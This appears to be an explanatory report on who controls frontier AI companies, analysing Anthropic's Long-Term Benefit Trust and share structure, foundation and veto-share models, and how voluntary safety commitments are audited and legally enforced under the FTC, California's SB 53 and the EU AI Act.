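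Anthropic gradually introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a five-member board on which the Trust would elect one director, then two, then three. The timing depended on dates and fundraising milestones, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them.

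The Trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, who held another of the Trust's seats, resigned, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter. His seat was still empty in late October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force early that month, the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees had the legal power to restore their majority by filling the seat, but they had left it empty for five months, even though choosing directors is their main job.

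The Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Four were in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

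None of them became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of its first trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They can't veto a contract or order a pause in training, but they can advise and can replace directors who ignore them.

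### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic gave stockholders a way to change the Trust without the Trust's consent. Until November 2025, one route required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T stock and nonvoting preferred shares. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes another that required majorities of both the founders' stock and the preferred stock. Some observers worried that Amazon and Google could help assemble such a vote. That risk is smaller now because Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote.

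The offering in November 2026 gave more of this power to insiders. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote, which new share issues can't dilute. The share also lets them elect the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters.

Employees can also affect one of the Trust's own four seats, called the "designated" seat. The board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for this seat and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The committee can do the same if the Trust removes the designated director without alleging misconduct.

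That single seat could determine who controls the board. The founders elect three of the seven directors, so they need one more vote for a majority, and the employees could help them get it.

The nominating committee is not independent of the founders either. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic has put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this work but exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic is exempt because the Trust elects most of its board, so a founder can legally help to reject the Trust's choice.

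The Trust gains power when the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt by shareholders to replace it, and the Trust still elects the majority. If the founders stay for decades, the Trust may not gain this power until long after the most important decisions about AI have been made.

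### The case for the Trust, and its missing test

The best argument for the Trust is that its trustees own no shares, so they lose no money when a cautious decision makes the company less valuable. Founders and employees do lose money when their company's value falls, and so does OpenAI's foundation. The trustees can also act long before a crisis by choosing directors who take the mission seriously, without having to persuade a court that a director has failed to balance competing interests.

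Anthropic's trustees have never publicly fought the founders. There is no public sign that they resisted when the company dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. They did not need to intervene in the dispute with the Pentagon, because management was already refusing to give way. The trustees may settle disagreements privately or defer to management, and outsiders could not easily tell which.

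Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or make the Trust less independent. Frazier also did not recall seeing any rule in the prospectus that gives the board the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

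Even clear legal powers might not be enough to control a company. OpenAI's directors had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they reinstated him after staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they now also have a formal vote.

Outsiders can do little to hold the trustees to their task. The company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust's terms, but the public cannot. In early October, loops complained that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the Trust can appoint.

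### Foundation ownership

Denmark has decades of experience with companies controlled by foundations. A founder irrevocably gives the controlling shares to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit with no owners. The board must follow the foundation's charter and usually chooses most of its own successors. A state regulator supervises the board, can remove its members, and must approve changes to the charter.

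The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. The foundation's A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that trade on the stock exchange, and the foundation's charter forbids it to sell them. A hostile bidder who bought every other share would still have only about 23% of the votes.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has shown that it will use its votes. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the American market for obesity drugs, the foundation demanded that it replace more directors, and sooner, than the board wanted. The company's chair and six other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair became the company's new chair. This is stronger evidence of control than anything in the record of Anthropic's Trust. However, the foundation was trying to fix the business, so the episode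 doesn't show that it would give up profit to defend an ethical limit.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark had more stable ownership, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. The survival results are usually summarized as showing that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. If the risk were constant, about 1.3% of foundation-owned companies and 5.6% of others would disappear each year.

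Foundation ownership doesn't seem to hurt profits. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose reported in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. Economists had some reason to expect them to do worse, because no owner with a personal stake supervises their managers.

Selection probably explains part of the difference in survival, since founders seldom leave a failing business to a foundation. Suppose half of all ordinary companies fail in their first ten years, and foundations receive only companies that have already lasted that long. They should then be compared with ordinary companies that also reached their tenth year, 20% of which would survive to their fortieth. The foundations' advantage would fall from six times to three. Founders who choose a foundation may also be unusually patient managers whose companies would have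 lasted anyway. Companies with a structure that blocks takeovers will also seldom be taken over.

The research also doesn't show whether foundation ownership would protect AI commitments, because it measured survival and financial results rather than broken promises. A foundation could own a company for a century while the managers rewrote its ethics policy every few years.

Thomsen and Henry Hansmann of Yale found that foundation-owned companies tended to do better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the business, for example by having different members. Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces the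 problem in safety oversight, where it would matter most.

### Founder votes and veto shares

Founders of technology companies more often keep control for themselves. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control, so this doesn't prove that founder control improves a company.

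A founder with voting control can stop other shareholders from overturning a company's commitments but remains free to drop them. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so no other shareholder could have forced the company to exempt the American military from its rules for using Llama.

A veto share lets its holder block a few listed decisions, such as a sale or a change of purpose, but not manage the company. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, gave one to the Purpose Foundation. The foundation can prevent anyone from selling the company for profit, and it has no financial reason to agree to a sale at any price.

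The holder of a veto also needs a clear right to go to court, which Ben & Jerry's independent directors lacked. Who the holder is matters a great deal. The US government obtained a veto share in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese rival. A similar share in an AI company would give the government another way to press for the removal of limits it disliked.

### A test case: double the price for dropping a weapons limit

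Suppose a defence contractor offers twice the market price for an AI company, on condition that the company drops its ban on fully autonomous weapons.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company would find the offer very hard to refuse. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that Musk's price was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that rejecting it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner.

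Directors of a public benefit corporation could refuse the offer, because they may weigh the harm from the weapons against the money, but they could also accept it. If they refused, shareholders could elect new directors at the next annual meeting who would be free to accept. With a staggered board, this would normally take two meetings. Shareholders who expect to double their money will probably wait that long, so the legal form on its own delays the sale by a year or two.

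Anthropic is much better protected against a hostile bid. Public shareholders have only 49.9% of the vote, so they could not approve a merger without the founders, and the board would have to agree first. Anthropic told investors that the Trust's share carries no vote on general shareholder matters, so the trustees could stop a merger only through the directors they appoint. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that the company had to give the Trust five days' notice before half the voting power changed hands.

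The protection is weaker if the founders want to sell. Each of them owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the first day's closing price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that wealth. A sale at double that price would give each founder another $23 billion, with nearly $19 billion of it going to charity. A founder could sincerely believe that the extra donations would do more good than keeping the weapons limit.

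If four of the seven founders agreed to sell, they would control the shareholder vote, and the directors they elect would need one ally on the board, possibly the designated director. If the Trust then tried to remove the designated director, the nominating committee could refer the matter to employees, many of whom own shares that would also double in value.

The founders could also lose control of the decision by disagreeing. If one left and the other six split evenly, the Class F votes would follow those of the public shareholders, who would probably want the money.

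A foundation like Novo Nordisk's could not sell its controlling shares without changing its charter, and its directors would gain nothing personally from the sale. The holder of a veto share could also block a sale. OpenAI's foundation can refuse to sell, but selling would roughly double its endowment.

A cheaper option for the contractor is to leave the company's ownership alone and offer a very large contract in return for an exception to the weapons ban. The ban is usually part of a usage policy, so the chief executive could grant the exception without a shareholder vote. A veto share would not block the exception unless its terms covered the policy. If the Trust or a foundation heard about the contract and objected, it could replace the directors, but by then the contractor might already have the model.

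To keep a weapons limit from being dropped later, a company could write it into its charter and require an outsider's consent to any amendment. The company would also need that consent to correct a badly drafted limit. No major AI developer is known to have adopted such a provision.

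## Outside audits and legal enforcement of published promises

Outsiders can check whether an AI company keeps its published promises, and in some places a public authority can punish it if it doesn't, but outsiders can't yet veto a change to the company's limits. Reporters mostly write about conflicts, so famous disputes such as Project Maven reveal little about how often companies keep their promises. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to count how often they do.

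### How many promises companies kept

The most detailed count of kept promises covers the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Each of the 16 signatories got a point for every question where its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on only 76% of them, largely because the commitments were vague.

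The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed about a year after most of the others. The companies did worst on securing model weights. The paper gives averages of both 17% and 22.9% for this, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. The highest average, 92.2% for labelling AI-generated images and audio, is inflated because half of the companies made no such models and got the points automatically.

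Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that published a lot and behaved badly could still score well. OpenAI's first place doesn't contradict Fortune's report that it left its superalignment team short of chips. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had good reason to do that anyway to sell them.

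A second set of promises dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, the signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks stating the thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They were to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later.

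The best tally of which companies have published frameworks is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In the version available in December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework and six had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. Some of the six had little left to write about, such as Inflection, which had stopped trying to build the most advanced models. This reason did not apply to Mistral in France or Z.ai in China, and neither had published a framework by June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

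For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades are opinions, since each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and a company could reasonably object to losing marks for not answering its survey or not endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. But the report's factual findings don't depend on the grades, and one of them exposes a weakness in the Seoul tally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta count as having complied because they had published frameworks. Yet all four had also "weakened or voided" pledges to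 pause if their models approached a danger threshold, and a promise not to proceed past such thresholds was the most important part of what they signed in Seoul.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

### What happens without penalties

The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary promises. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme with codes of conduct on pollution and safety. The programme set no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other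 chemical companies. Members polluted more than average for their sector when they joined, and then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had used membership as cover.

Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the records did not capture. In two 2013 papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, which supports the earlier finding on pollution, but reduced accidents by about 69%. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If the same is true of AI, voluntary promises should work better for protecting model weights from theft, which companies want to do anyway, than for refusing profitable customers.

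Many companies that could sell AI to the military would not refuse to in the first place. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) surveyed 111 American AI companies with products the Pentagon might use, out of 370 invited. The respondents knew how their companies made business decisions, and Bowne also interviewed people at 15 of the companies. About 65% of the companies surveyed were comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, and 11% were not.

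No interviewee called ethical concerns about military use an absolute "deal breaker", but several from start-ups said their companies would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use, even with a human in control. One interviewee objected more strongly over intellectual property, saying that giving the government unlimited rights to the company's technology "would absolutely be a deal breaker".

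Bowne was a serving military lawyer, and companies opposed to defence work had little reason to answer his survey. About three-quarters of the companies that answered had already worked for the Pentagon. He also finished the thesis three years before the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms, so his interviewees weren't deciding whether to give up a published limit. Anthropic later treated such a limit as a deal breaker. Still, the survey helps explain why the Pentagon expected to find other suppliers.

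### How law reaches a voluntary promise

If an American company voluntarily promises consumers that its AI is safe, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the promise as a claim about the product. The agency considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. In 2024, the agency acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

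The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally negotiates an order, and it can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook, for example, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it.

The FTC's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI could test whether this approach works for promises about AI safeguards. The agency has demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. States have similar laws, and in October eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot harms under-18s. They modelled the suit on New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

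California's SB 53 applies in full to AI developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must follow their own safety frameworks and must not make materially false statements about how they are implementing them. If they make a material change to a framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. This reporting duty can go further than a company's own policies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

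An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, because of this rating, the framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had broken the law.

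The European Union relies less on the wording of companies' own promises. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has declined. The Act still binds all of them if they offer such models in Europe.

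| | FTC | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority can punish | Misleading consumers | Breaking the company's own framework, failing to report, or making false statements | Breaking duties in the Act, whatever the company promised |
| Largest penalty | Usually no fine for a first offence, then over $50,000 per violation of an order | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
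| If the company openly drops a promise | Usually lawful for future customers | Lawful, but the company must publish its reasons | The duties in the Act still apply |
| Military use | Reached only if the company misled consumers about it | Lawful federal activity falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt |

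The penalties differ greatly in size. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion, ten times the value of the company's Pentagon agreement.

None of the three would have settled the dispute over that agreement. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model to choose targets, SB 53 would not require the developer's framework to address the risk. The EU exemption is similar in scope. The FTC could act if a company told consumers that it banned autonomous weapons while secretly allowing them, but it would have to show that the claim mattered to people choosing a chatbot. The campaign to delete ChatGPT in February suggests that such claims matter to some of them.

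### The incentive to promise less

A law that holds companies to their published promises gives them a reason to commit to less. Suppose a developer intends to spend six weeks testing each new model for dangerous biological knowledge. If its framework says "six weeks" and it releases a model after four, it risks a fine under California's SB 53. If the framework says "appropriate testing" instead, four weeks will probably be enough. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain topics, including how the developer sets risk thresholds and whether it uses outside evaluators, but doesn't set the thresholds itself.

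Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet the California and EU rules, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation is reasonable because it lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it falls short. It also means that the promises with legal force may be the more modest ones.

Little direct evidence yet suggests that these laws have made promises vaguer. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also criticized some for lacking numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits, but frameworks had those defects before the laws existed.

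The more a company publishes about its safeguards, the more statements the FTC can compare with its conduct. Because the FTC has no minimum standard for AI safety that applies to everyone, its investigation could lead companies to publish less. Legislators can limit this problem by setting such a minimum, as the EU does.

### The White House accord and its auditors

It will soon be possible to count how many companies keep their promises under another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives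 Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord is easier to verify than the 2023 commitments, because anyone will be able to see in January whether six companies have named six auditors. The 2023 commitments had no deadlines and no system for checking compliance, and Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific enough for the public to verify. But the accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses the January deadline faces no penalty.

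Outside audits can be unreliable when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) examines factories in Gujarat, India, that hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

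Under the accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did. An AI auditor also has a harder job than a pollution inspector because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. The audits will be more credible if the auditors can see unreleased models, publish their findings without the company's permission and keep their fees after a bad report.

The government's independence is also in question. Staff at the federal centre that tests AI models were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). At its first meeting, in October, the task force assigned Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. Michael is the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo calling it a hostile party. He may build a good system, but a company would have reason to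 hesitate before reporting that the military had misused its model.

Congress could replace the accord with binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check the models, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.
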